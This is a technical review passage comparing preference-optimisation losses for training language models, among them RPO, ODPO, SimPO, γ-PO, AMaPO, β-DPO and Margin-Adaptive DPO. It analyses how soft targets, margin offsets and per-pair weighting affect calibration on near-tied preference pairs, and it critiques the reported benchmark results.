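A few months before MMPO, NVIDIA described a loss with the same gradient. Most of the preference pairs for Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct were synthetic, and a reward model had ranked them. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), DPO lowered the likelihoods of both responses while increasing the difference between them, even when the preferred response was good. The report argues that because DPO ignores the quality gap, it overfits and makes the model unlearn good responses that lost to slightly better ones.

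NVIDIA's remedy, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), trains the implicit margin to approximate the gap between the reward model's scores. As Sun and colleagues describe it, the original version minimises

KL(σ(η · g) ‖ σ(d)),

where g is the difference in reward scores and η a scaling constant. This KL divergence compares two probabilities for the same pair, not two language models. It equals MMPO's cross-entropy minus a term that depends only on the target. That term has no effect on training, so when η equals γ and the scores are the same, RPO and MMPO update the model identically.

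RPO might help when the losing response is also good. Suppose two responses score 10 and 9, with η = 0.33 and β = 0.1. RPO's loss is lowest when the winner has gained 3.3 log units relative to the loser, a factor of 27. For DPO to reach a 99% prediction on the same pair, the winner must gain 46 log units relative to the loser. RPO therefore puts much less pressure on the model to suppress the response that scored 9, though it doesn't prevent both responses from losing likelihood together.

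NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO on 300,000 pairs, filtering winners for quality less strictly than it had for DPO, and released the result as Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. This shows that the loss works at the scale of a large commercial model. RPO was the last of several training stages, so the final model's quality can't be credited to soft targets alone.

Sun and colleagues use RPO as a common framework for several losses, which differ in their target margin and in how they penalise missing it.

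| Loss | Target margin | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | cross-entropy |
| Conservative DPO | log((1 − ε)/ε), the same for all pairs | cross-entropy |
| IPO | 1/2, the same for all pairs | squared distance |
| MMPO and the original RPO | proportional to the quality gap | cross-entropy |
| Reward-model distillation | the reward model's score difference | squared distance |

### Distilling a reward model

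Reward-model distillation comes from Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They first train a reward model on the preference labels and then minimise

(Δr − d)²,

where Δr is the reward model's score for one response minus its score for the other. It doesn't matter which response people preferred, so the loss can also use pairs that nobody has labelled. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover all possible prompts and responses, and the model can represent any distribution, the minimum is the same model that reinforcement learning from human feedback would find with that reward.

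Squared distance and cross-entropy have the same optimal margin for a single pair, but they weight errors differently when a model can't fit every pair. If the margin is 0.5 too high on a tied pair, the prediction is 62% instead of 50%. The same error on a pair with a target of 95% changes the prediction by only 2 points. Squared distance penalises the two errors equally, while cross-entropy penalises the error on the tie several times more, which makes it better for calibrating near ties.

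Distillation needs no γ if the reward model was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, because the differences between its scores are already log-odds. But the resulting targets are only calibrated if the reward model is. The reward model learns from the same hard labels as DPO, so it can also be overconfident. Even if regularisation keeps its scores finite, a reward difference of 5 on a near-tied pair still gives a target of more than 99%. Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that distillation depends on a reliable reward model, and they address this by using several reward models and adding an extra penalty for moving away from the reference model.

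Their main experiment tested bias, not calibration. They relabelled a dataset of Reddit summaries with a reward model whose scores they treated as the true reward, then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20% to 80% of the time. It won 61% of the time in the full relabelled data, so the sets favoring short summaries were the most misleading. When the longer summary won half the time or less, every method with distillation achieved a higher true reward than DPO and IPO did, and distilling five reward models trained on data with different length biases generally worked best. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best.

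Without a deliberate bias, the benefit almost disappeared. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, a judge model compared a model distilled from one reward model with the DPO model, and each won 48.2% of comparisons. A model distilled from the set of reward models won 49.7%, and the DPO model won 46.9%. So a better source of targets helps when the labels are misleading, but these results don't show whether it brings predicted probabilities closer to human ones.

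### Better predictions, worse text

Soft labels can also come from a language model's judgments instead of scores. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, Furuta and colleagues (2024) prompted Google's PaLM 2-L to choose the preferable of two responses. They computed each soft label from the relative probabilities of the two possible answers, averaged over both orders of the responses. In popular datasets, most of these labels lay between 0.95 and 1. If people would disagree more often than such labels imply, training on them passes the judge's overconfidence on to the new model.

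To obtain less one-sided labels, the researchers built new pairs by setting winners from existing datasets against responses from PaLM 2-L. They also made a dataset from Plasma Plan, a collection of step-by-step plans for everyday tasks. They then trained a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, with three losses. One was DPO with the judge's choices as hard labels. Another was the cross-entropy that MMPO uses, with the judge's probabilities as targets. (The paper refers to this loss as conservative DPO, although its targets differ from pair to pair.) The third was their own geometric loss,

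−log σ((2p − 1) · d).

One soft-target version of DPO replaces each response's likelihood with a weighted geometric average of both responses' likelihoods. When the soft target p is 1, this is ordinary DPO, and when p is 0.5, the pair has no influence on training.

The geometric loss slows training on near ties but sets no finite target. With a label of p = 0.55, the margin keeps growing after the prediction reaches 55%. The multiplier is 0.1, so the initial weight is 0.05 instead of DPO's 0.5. The weight also shrinks more slowly as the margin grows, and above a margin of about 3 it is larger than DPO's. In the earlier calculation for an isolated pair, DPO needs about 21 units of time to reach a prediction of 95% and the geometric loss about 64, but they take almost equally long to reach 99%. The geometric loss may therefore keep predictions on near ties moderate if training is short.

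The table shows how often the PaLM 2-L judge preferred each model's response to a reference response from PaLM 2-L.

| Dataset | DPO, hard labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels | Geometric loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan without the most confident labels | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

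Cross-entropy with soft labels did worst where moderate labels were most common, trailing DPO by 16 points in the last row. Yet on Plasma Plan it predicted the judge's preferences more accurately, on average, than the other two methods. DPO predicted 94.0% of choices correctly on pairs like those in training, but only 61.6% when the pairs contained responses from GPT-4.

Furuta and colleagues explain the contrast with a simulation. A model chooses among 100 actions whose reward rises steadily from the first to the last, and its training data cluster around the 20th and 70th. Cross-entropy with soft labels recovered the preference probabilities accurately, but the most likely action stayed in the low-reward cluster because those actions were too common in the data for correct preferences to outweigh. DPO and the geometric loss moved more probability to the high-reward actions. The researchers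 argue that, because the language models in the experiments always wrote the most likely next token, fitting preferences accurately can produce worse text than exaggerating them.

A developer can move the model further by lowering β instead of exaggerating the preferences. In the simulation, dividing the learned rewards by a small enough β would make a high-reward action the most likely one without changing the predicted preferences. For DPO and the geometric loss, Furuta and colleagues tried β from 0.1 to 0.5 on Plasma Plan and found the best results at 0.1 and 0.3. A soft-label model may need a β well below 0.1 before its text can be compared fairly with DPO's. Differences in β and in how close the targets are to hard labels could also explain why the same cross-entropy beat DPO in Kim and colleagues' experiments but lost to it here.

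## Offsets that demand a minimum margin

With a soft target, training stops raising the margin once it reaches a chosen value. An offset sets a minimum instead. The loss is

−log σ(d − m),

where m is the offset. The derivative with respect to d is −σ(m − d), so gradient descent pushes a pair as hard as DPO would push a pair whose margin is smaller by m. At the start of training, an offset of 2 raises the weight on a pair from 0.5 to 0.88. The weight returns to 0.5 when d reaches 2 and stays positive at every finite margin. With hard labels, the best margin is still infinite.

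### Annotators' ratings in Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used offsets to train the reward model for its Llama 2 chat models. Annotators chose the better of two responses and then rated how much better it was. A reward model scores each response directly, so d is the difference between the two scores. Meta compared two sets of offsets with the ordinary loss. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with annotators on held-out pairs.

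| Annotator's rating | Small offset | Large offset | Accuracy, no offset | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

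The offsets helped most on the clearest pairs, and moving from small to large offsets lowered accuracy on the closest pairs by 0.7 points. These effects are small. Even with 14,000 test pairs, each overall accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.4 points.

Meta's scheme gives the closest pairs an offset of zero, so they keep the ordinary loss. It strengthens the training signal on clear pairs without weakening it on near ties, which made up a growing share of the data as the chat models improved and annotators found it harder to choose.

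The reward model agreed with annotators on about 54% of the closest pairs, so a calibrated model would have an average confidence of about 54% on them. The ablation measured accuracy, not confidence, but a histogram of the scores is concerning because offsets pushed them towards two separate extremes, and larger offsets did so more strongly. *Llama 2* recommends more work on reward calibration because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts. The same report describes its reward models as well calibrated, but only in the sense that average scores rise with people's quality ratings of single responses, which doesn't show whether the predicted probabilities for pairs are right.

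### ODPO and the logarithm of the gap

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) applied the idea to DPO and named the result ODPO. The derivation starts by adding an independent random error to each response's implicit reward. The errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, so the difference between two of them follows the logistic distribution. The winner's noisy reward is then higher than the loser's with probability σ(d), as in the Bradley-Terry model, and exceeds it by more than m with probability σ(d − m). ODPO maximises the second probability.

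ODPO's loss sets no upper limit on the margin because it maximises the probability of a difference above m, which keeps rising with d. A method that treated the score gap as a noisy measurement of the reward difference would instead maximise the logistic density at m, σ(d − m) · σ(m − d), which peaks at d = m.

The offset is α · f(g), where g is the quality gap, f is an increasing function and α sets the strength. For their main experiments Amini and colleagues chose α = 1 and the logarithm, so m = log g. The loss then simplifies to

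log(1 + g · e^(−d)),

and the weight on a pair is g / (g + e^d), or g / (1 + g) at the start of training. A gap of 1 gives ordinary DPO. A larger gap gives a positive offset and a harder push. A smaller gap gives a negative offset, so the loss no longer demands a lead at all. At a gap of 0.05 the offset is −3.0 and the initial weight is about 0.05, a tenth of DPO's.

For a single pair in isolation, the earlier calculation of training time becomes

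d + (e^d − 1) / g = t.

| Training time, t | Prediction, gap of 0.05 | Prediction, gap of 1 (as in DPO) | Prediction, gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 61% | 69% |
| 21 | 67% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 86% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The near tie still reaches 95%, but it takes about 17 times as long as under DPO. In a short training run, the log offset could keep confidence on near ties moderate, much as early stopping would if each pair had its own stopping time.

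The rule also depends on the units of the scores. Dividing every score by 10 subtracts 2.3 from every offset. For example, a gap of 3 on a ten-point scale gives an offset of 1.1, but the same gap on a one-point scale is 0.3 and gives an offset of −1.2. Developers could avoid this dependence by learning the offsets from people who compare one pair's gap with another's.

### Results with ODPO

Amini and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, which they scored with a sentiment classifier. Negative reviews score between 0 and 0.5 and positive ones between 1.5 and 2. The scores of two reviews with the same sentiment therefore differ by at most 0.5, which gives an offset of −0.69 or lower and an initial weight of at most a third. For reviews with opposite sentiments, the initial weight is between a half and two thirds. So in this experiment ODPO differed from DPO mainly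 by giving close pairs less weight.

The ODPO paper trained models with 14 values of β, sampled twice from each model, and plotted positive sentiment against KL divergence from the reference model. The Pareto front consists of the results that no other result beats on both measures. All of the results on the front came from ODPO when training used 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% did when it used 7,500.

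In a second experiment, GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters continued prompts that tended to elicit toxic text. ODPO produced all the points on the Pareto front with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs, and 57% of them with 10,000. DPO barely reduced toxicity at the two smaller dataset sizes, while ODPO cut it almost in half. At 10,000 pairs, DPO came much closer to ODPO. A thousand extra pairs seem unlikely to make that much difference, so chance may explain part of the earlier gap.

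The third experiment used Reddit summaries that people had rated on a seven-point scale. The smallest possible gap between a winner and a loser is 1, so the closest pairs had the ordinary DPO loss and the rest had positive offsets. GPT-4 compared summaries from the ODPO and DPO models at five sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is, and ODPO won 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57% of the comparisons. With 100 test prompts, the standard error is 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above chance. Against human-written summaries, ODPO had a higher average win rate than DPO at all five temperatures, and the difference was significant at two.

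ODPO's largest advantages came from the tasks where the offset could weaken the push on close pairs, though the tasks also differ in many other ways. An ablation on film reviews gives more direct evidence. With 5,000 pairs, a log offset brought the probability of positive sentiment to about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4. With the raw gap as the offset, reaching that probability took a divergence of about 1. The raw gap is never negative, so it pushes close pairs at least as hard as DPO does. However, the log offset did more than slow training down, since raising α from 0 to 1 in a separate test with 7,500 pairs tended to increase both positive sentiment and divergence.

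### What an offset does to calibration

In these experiments the winner was always the response with the higher score, so the loss never penalized a margin for being too large. A fairer test of an offset is how it would behave with labels sampled from people.

Suppose people prefer A to B with frequency p, and the same offset m applies to whichever response wins. If d is the margin of A over B, the average loss is

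−p · log σ(d − m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d − m),

and it is lowest where

p · σ(m − d) = (1 − p) · σ(m + d).

For p = 0.6 and m = 2, the best margin is finite, at d = 1.40, but the resulting prediction is σ(1.40) ≈ 80%, which is 20 points too high.

A large offset drives the margin past its calibrated value because it gives labels in both directions nearly full weight. At the calibrated margin of 0.41, DPO gives a weight of 0.4 to each of the 60% of labels that favor A and 0.6 to each of the 40% that favor B, so their effects on the margin cancel. With an offset of 2, the weights at the same margin are 0.83 and 0.92. The majority's total effect is then larger, and the margin has to grow much further before the two cancel.

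The table shows the prediction at the best margin. In the last column, the offset equals the true reward difference, log(p / (1 − p)), so it shrinks with the gap.

| True preference | No offset | Offset of 1 | Offset of 2 | Offset equal to the reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 59% | 69% | 56% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 80% | 62% |
| 75% | 75% | 86% | 94% | 87% |
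| 95% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 99.7% |

An offset that shrinks with the gap does little harm to calibration on near ties, but it leaves predictions for clearer pairs too high, for example by 12 points when the true preference is 75%. The log offset can even make predictions for near ties underconfident. At a gap of 0.05, the best prediction for a 55–45 pair is 53%.

The result changes if the sign of the offset follows the scores instead of the label. Suppose the judge scores A higher. When a person chooses A, the loss subtracts m from A's margin as before. When a person chooses B, the loss adds m to B's margin, because the scores point the other way. The average loss is then lowest at

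d = m + log(p / (1 − p)).

With an offset of 2, the model would predict 92% for a 60–40 pair and 88% for an exact tie. Even an offset equal to the true reward difference would double the log-odds, turning 55% into 60% and 75% into 90%. Uncorrected, these predictions are worse than those in the table, but a developer can correct them by subtracting the offset from the margin, because σ(d − m) equals p exactly.

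A correction also exists when the offset follows the label. Rearranging the condition for the lowest loss gives

p = σ(m + d) / (σ(m + d) + σ(m − d)).

Both corrections require the pair's offset, so if offsets vary between pairs, the developer must also score the two responses at test time. Neither correction works if the model has memorised a single label for each pair.

### One offset for every pair

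SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in *SimPO* (2024), uses the same offset for all pairs. It also drops the reference model. A response's implicit reward is β times the average log-likelihood per token, and the loss is

−log σ(s − m),

where s is the winner's reward minus the loser's. According to *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), m is typically between 0.5 and 1.4. That paper describes the push on a pair as persisting until the winner's lead in log-likelihood is at least m/β. In fact, the weight at that point is still one half, and it declines only gradually as the lead grows.

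*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes SimPO's preference probability as σ(s − m), which is hard to interpret as a probability. If two responses are identical and the offset is 1, each has a 27% chance of being preferred, which leaves 46% unaccounted for. Rao and Kupper's model would assign the remainder to ties, but SimPO's data have no tie label. Using σ(s) instead makes the two probabilities add up to 1, but with sampled labels, if the model can fit each pair separately, a constant offset inflates them as the table above shows.

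SimPO often produces better chat models than DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on four models. SimPO had a higher length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for all four (54.3% against 46.8% for Llama 3 8B, for example). On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers to 500 difficult prompts with GPT-4's, DPO did better for two of the four. These results don't isolate the effect of the offset, because SimPO also removes the reference model and normalises for length.

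### Offsets set from the model's own margins

Sun, Wu and colleagues object that a constant offset treats ambiguous pairs like clear ones. In their example, a prompt about relieving stress at work, going hiking is barely better advice than stretching during breaks, but talking to friends is much better advice than getting drunk. For a Mistral model with the SimPO objective on UltraFeedback, they found an average margin of 0.18, with only a tenth of pairs above 0.84. An offset of 1 would therefore exceed the margin of more than 90% of the pairs.

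Their method, γ-PO, chooses a separate offset for each pair in a training batch by minimising

−log σ(r − mᵢ) + τ · KL(offsets ‖ uniform),

averaged over the batch, where r is the pair's current margin and mᵢ its offset. The first term favors low offsets, most strongly for pairs with small margins. The second treats the offsets' shares of their total as a probability distribution and penalizes its distance from equal shares, with a strength of τ. As a result, pairs with small margins get smaller offsets and pairs with large margins get bigger ones.

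γ-PO takes its margins from the model in training, not from a judge. This works if the model is already unsure about the pairs that divide people. But if the model has become overconfident on a near tie, perhaps because of what it learned from clear pairs, γ-PO raises that pair's offset and pushes the margin up further. It also lowers the offset for clear pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

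Sun, Wu and colleagues argue that γ-PO acts as label smoothing, with more smoothing for ambiguous pairs. They set the γ-PO loss equal to a smoothed loss and solve for ε, the share of labels that the smoothing treats as wrong. To a first approximation, ε has the same sign as the change in the offset whenever the model ranks the pair correctly. Lowering the offset of such a pair therefore gives a negative ε, the opposite of smoothing. The approximation also requires the change in the offset to be much smaller than the margin, which rules out pairs with margins close to zero. Even when the two losses are equal at a given margin, their optima differ, because smoothing gives each pair a finite best margin and γ-PO doesn't.

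The benchmark results are better than this argument. The table compares SimPO with and without γ-PO, using length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, with γ-PO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Arena-Hard, with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 54.3% | 55.4% | 31.5% | 37.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.3% | 31.2% | 20.7% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.9% | 72.0% | 55.3% | 62.0% |
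| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.3% | 39.0% | 59.0% | 64.8% |

The standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 are around 1.4 points, so the smaller gains there may be due to chance, but three of the four gains on Arena-Hard are more substantial. Each training pair consists of the best and worst of five responses. This selection removes many near ties before training, so the experiment is a poor test of how γ-PO treats them.

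AMaPO, from Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, moves the offset in the other direction. They argue that existing losses waste effort on pairs the model already ranks correctly and give too little to those it ranks wrongly. Their loss starts from SimPO and compares each pair's margin s with the mean μ and standard deviation of the margins in its batch. If s is above the mean, the offset is zero. Otherwise it is

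m = β · e^k, where k = μ · (μ − s) / (standard deviation).

This assumes a positive mean, as the method intends. Suppose a batch has a mean and standard deviation of 1, and β is 3, the value that worked best in the paper's tests. A pair with a margin of 1.01 then has no offset and a weight of 0.27, while a pair with a margin of 0.99 has an offset of about 3 and a weight of 0.88.

This is bad for near ties. A calibrated 55–45 pair has a margin of 0.2, well below the mean, so in the same batch its offset is 6.7 and its weight is above 0.99. A pair's margin can be small because the responses are equally good or because the model has yet to learn the preference, and AMaPO cannot distinguish the two cases. It gives both kinds of pair nearly the maximum weight until their margins reach the average.

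Deng and colleagues aimed to improve ranking, and AMaPO outscored both DPO and SimPO on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model prefers the better of two responses when style may be misleading. The Llama 3 8B base model scored 54.6% with DPO, 56.9% with SimPO and 58.6% with AMaPO. When the better response had the worse style, the scores were 15.0%, 23.3% and 25.4%, respectively. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 18.2% with DPO, 22.0% with SimPO and 26.4% with AMaPO.

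The ablations give less support to the rule that sets the offset to zero for high-margin pairs. Dropping it raised the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 46.1 to 48.6%, although the MT-Bench score fell from 7.2 to 6.7. A larger β also narrowed the spread of the differences between the winner's and loser's probabilities and lowered the winners' typical likelihood, even where it improved ranking.

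### Structure-aware DPO

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that preference training needs a margin. They prove that bringing the DPO loss, or a similar loss, close to its lowest achievable value does not guarantee a reduction in the share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The theorem applies to any class of models where, for every ε > 0, there is some pair of responses that no model in the class can separate by more than ε. Their main example of such pairs is near-synonyms.

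Suppose ε is 0.001. A model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.6931, and the best model in the class has a loss of 0.6926. The losses differ by only 0.0005, but the first model has not learned which response is better, and its tie counts as an error in the proof. As ε shrinks, the loss can get arbitrarily close to its minimum while the ranking error stays at 100%.

The theorem requires an upper limit on the separation. If training can scale up a model's scores without limit, it can turn any correct ordering, however narrow, into an arbitrarily large margin, and the condition fails. Mohri and Zhong prove that DPO does rank the training pairs correctly in this case, provided the dataset is finite, its labels never contradict one another and the model can fit them all. But DPO achieves this by driving the margins towards infinity, so it becomes most overconfident under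 the same conditions that guarantee the right order.

With an offset of m, each pair that the model ranks wrongly has a loss of at least log(1 + e^m). The share of wrongly ranked pairs is therefore at most the average loss divided by log(1 + e^m). If the average loss is 0.3, that share is at most 43% without an offset and 14% with an offset of 2. The tighter bound requires larger margins. If all pairs have the same margin, a loss of 0.3 corresponds to a predicted preference probability of 74% without the offset and 95% with it.

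However, an offset does not solve the problem in the original example. The full bound includes a term for how far the models fall short of the required margin. If no model can separate two responses by more than 0.001, that term is close to 1 for any sizeable offset, so the bound still allows an error rate of nearly 100%.

Mohri and Zhong also criticise constant offsets. Demanding a large margin between two responses that mean the same thing forces the model to invent a difference, which they expect to cause bias and instability. Their structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) sets the offset to

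m = τ · (distance between the two responses),

where τ is a constant. The distance can come from embeddings, which represent the meaning of text as vectors, or from edit distance for code. It can also be the gap between a reward model's scores, and then the offset depends on quality, as in ODPO with a raw gap.

The offset is never negative, so SA-DPO pushes even identical-sounding responses apart at least as hard as DPO does. With an embedding distance, it uses similarity as a substitute for equal quality, so the Canberra and Sydney answers would probably get a small offset. Mohri and Zhong suggest that lower margins might help for pairs that divide people, but a distance between texts doesn't measure how divided people are.

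In experiments on UltraFeedback and a smaller dataset, SA-DPO achieved a head-to-head win rate of 58.5%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model exceeded a target margin on 58.0% of test pairs with DPO, 63.0% with SimPO and 72.3% with SA-DPO. SA-DPO therefore separates responses as intended, but the model's probabilities may still be inaccurate, since an overconfident model would also exceed its targets.

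### The right order and the right probability

A constant offset can keep small errors from reversing the order of a near tie. On a 55–45 pair, a calibrated margin is only 0.2, so an error of 0.3 in the wrong direction reverses the ranking. With an offset of 2 and sampled labels, a margin of 0.79 minimizes the loss, and the same error leaves the order intact. The gain is small, though, because 45% of people prefer the other response anyway.

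The 69% prediction that comes with this margin does no harm if developers use the model only to pick the better response. It matters if they use the probability itself, for example to decide which pairs to send to human reviewers. If they sent only pairs below 60%, they would miss this pair.

Temperature scaling cannot fully correct the distortion, because an offset increases small margins by a larger factor than large ones. At an offset of 2, dividing every margin by 1.66 corrects the prediction for a 95–5 pair but leaves a 55–45 pair at 62%. Dividing by 3.9 corrects the 55–45 pair but lowers the 95–5 pair to 78%.

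Replacing the logistic loss with a hinge loss would remove the incentive to raise a pair's margin beyond the offset. The hinge loss is max(0, m − d), where d is the margin and m is the offset, so it falls to zero once the margin reaches the offset. SLiC, an earlier method, applies a loss of this kind to the two responses' log-likelihoods, with the same offset for every pair. If the offset matched each pair's true reward difference, a hinge loss would raise the margin to the calibrated value and no further. But it would not lower the margin if training on other pairs had already raised it too far.

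## Weighting, rescaling or dropping near-tied pairs

Soft targets and offsets change the training objective for each pair. A developer can instead keep the DPO loss and change how much each pair counts, by weighting it, adjusting β for it or leaving it out. Researchers disagree about near-tied pairs. Some treat them as noise and reduce their influence or remove them, while others consider them the most informative pairs in the dataset and increase their influence.

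### What a weight can change

Suppose a developer multiplies the loss on a pair by a positive weight k that doesn't depend on which response the label favors. If people prefer A to B with frequency p, the derivative of the average loss becomes k · (σ(d) − p), which is still zero at σ(d) = p. With a hard label, the best margin is still infinite. The weight changes only how fast the margin approaches that optimum. In the earlier calculation for an isolated pair, a weight of 0.1 increases the time to a 95% prediction from 21 units to 210, so the weight's effect depends on when training stops.

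Weights have a more lasting effect when pairs share parameters. Suppose the model fits one margin to a group of 55–45 pairs and an equally large group of 95–5 pairs because it can't distinguish them. If the labels are sampled from people, the best shared prediction is the weighted average of the two groups' preference frequencies.

| Weight on near ties (clear pairs have 1) | Shared prediction |
|---|---|
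| 3 | 65% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0 (dropped) | 95% |

Giving near-tied pairs less weight makes the model more overconfident about them, because their divided labels were keeping the margin small. Giving them more weight reduces the overconfidence but makes predictions on the clear pairs worse, and no weight gives the right prediction for both groups.

### A lower beta for close pairs

Much of the case for amplifying close pairs comes from *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small Pythia models on two versions of Anthropic's dialogue data. The "low gap" version was the original dataset, and the "high gap" version kept the preferred responses but replaced the rejected ones with responses from a fine-tuned Pythia model. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the 1.4-billion-parameter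 model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the low-gap data, but a higher β helped on the high-gap data. Wu and colleagues conclude that close pairs are informative enough to justify large updates, while easy pairs can lead to overfitting.

"Low gap" here describes the source of the rejected response, not a quality score. Anthropic's data include many clear preferences, and a model might separate the high-gap pairs just by recognising Pythia's style. The experiment shows that the best β depends on the dataset, but not that it depends on each pair's quality gap.

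β-DPO adjusts β for each training batch:

β for the batch = β₀ · [1 + α · (mean margin in the batch − running mean)],

where β₀ is typically 0.1, α is between 0 and 1, and the margins are the model's own implicit margins. A filter also keeps only 80% of each batch, favoring pairs with margins near the running mean. Wu and colleagues argue that pairs with very large margins teach the model little, and that very negative margins may indicate wrong labels.

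However, lowering β for one batch doesn't necessarily produce a bigger update. The derivative of the loss with respect to the log-likelihood ratio, d/β, is −β · σ(−d). For a pair with a margin of zero, halving β halves this gradient. Lowering β slightly makes the gradient larger only when the margin is above about 1.3. A low β mainly lets the model move further before the gradient fades, which requires β to stay low throughout training, as it did in the experiment with fixed values. In β-DPO the low value applies to a single batch, and the Pythia experiments trained on each pair only once. With plain gradient descent, β-DPO may therefore take smaller steps than DPO on batches of close pairs.

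With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the full method raised the win rate from DPO's 51.5% to 57.1%. The batch-level β alone reached 55.2%, and the filter alone 53.4%. Setting β separately for each pair follows the original reasoning most closely, but on a mixture with 40% high-gap pairs it won only 16.8% of comparisons, compared with 29.2% for DPO and 34.9% for the batch-level version. Wu and colleagues attribute this to outliers that received extreme values of β.

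They also tried removing a fifth of each batch by gradient size. Removing the pairs with the largest gradients worked best, and they describe these pairs as having the smallest difference between winner and loser and being prone to reversed labels. This may not be evidence for dropping near ties, because the DPO weight σ(−d) is largest when the margin is strongly negative. Many of the removed pairs were probably ones the model ranked backwards, not ones it scored as nearly tied.

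### Margin-Adaptive DPO

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, objects that a batch-level β is a compromise between unlike pairs, and that the linear formula can even make β negative. Rho's alternative sets a weight for each pair. It first trains a reward model on the preference data and takes h, the winner's reward minus the loser's. A coefficient c is above 1 when the size of h is below a threshold and falls below 1 when it is above. The method multiplies the DPO loss by

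w = σ(c · h) / σ(h).

If the reward model contradicts the label by more than the threshold, the weight is 1.

Unlike k, this weight depends on which response won. For a 55–45 pair with an accurate reward model and c = 3, h is 0.2 and the weight is 1.17 when the label favors the more popular response, and h is −0.2 and the weight is 0.79 when it favors the other. Multiplying each weight by how often its label occurs gives 0.65 and 0.35, so training proceeds as if 65% of people preferred the more popular response. For any pair below the threshold, the average loss is the same cross-entropy as MMPO's, with a target of σ(c · h), so it is lowest at d = c · h.

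| True preference | Target at c = 2 | Target at c = 3 | Target at c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 65% | 69% |
| 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| 75% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

Rho proves that the loss has this optimum and presents the overstatement as an advantage, arguing that small preferences are subtle but informative and that exaggerating them makes the model learn them more aggressively, as a lower β would. A near tie doesn't count for more in total, since the two weights average to 1 over sampled labels, but labels that agree with the reward model count for more and the others for less. If each pair has only one label and the model can fit it separately, w acts as a constant and the best margin is infinite again.

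The method is also meant to lower the targets for clear pairs, but it barely does. Above the threshold, labels that contradict the reward model keep a weight of 1, and the best margin becomes log[σ(c · h) · (1 + e^h)]. This margin is at most log 2 (about 0.7) below h, however small c is, so a pair with a reward difference of 8 still has a target above 7.3.

To test the method, Rho fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model on positive film reviews and had it continue the openings of negative ones. A sentiment classifier gave each text a reward from −3 to 3, and random noise turned the rewards into Bradley-Terry labels. In the high-quality dataset, the model wrote both responses in each pair. A real negative review appeared in every pair of the low-quality dataset and in half the pairs of the medium-quality one. The table shows the mean reward of the trained models' texts.

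| Method | High quality | Medium quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.48 |
| IPO | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| β-DPO | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.76 |
| Margin-Adaptive DPO | 2.23 | 2.23 | 1.95 |

The reported standard errors are at most 0.05, so the gains are real for this task. Amplifying low-margin pairs without dampening the others did about as well as the full method, and stronger amplification gave better scores on all three datasets.

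But the score only measures how positive the texts are, so it can reward exaggeration, and Rho doesn't report how far each model moved from the reference. Many of the runs also exaggerated clear preferences. Rho's tests included a threshold of 7, but true rewards can differ by at most 6, so an accurate reward model would place every pair below the threshold. With that threshold and a maximum c of 4, the coefficient is 3.98 for a 55–45 pair and 1.77 for a reward difference of 6. If c were the same for all pairs, the loss would have the same optimal language model as ordinary DPO with β divided by c. All methods used a β of 0.1, so Rho has no comparison with DPO at a β between 0.025 and 0.05. Without that comparison, the results don't show that close pairs in particular need amplifying. Rho lists the small model and synthetic labels as limitations.

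### Weighting labels by reliability

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the possibility that a label is wrong. Their method gives each label a reliability w between 0 and 1 and uses the loss

−log[w · σ(d) + (1 − w) · σ(−d)].

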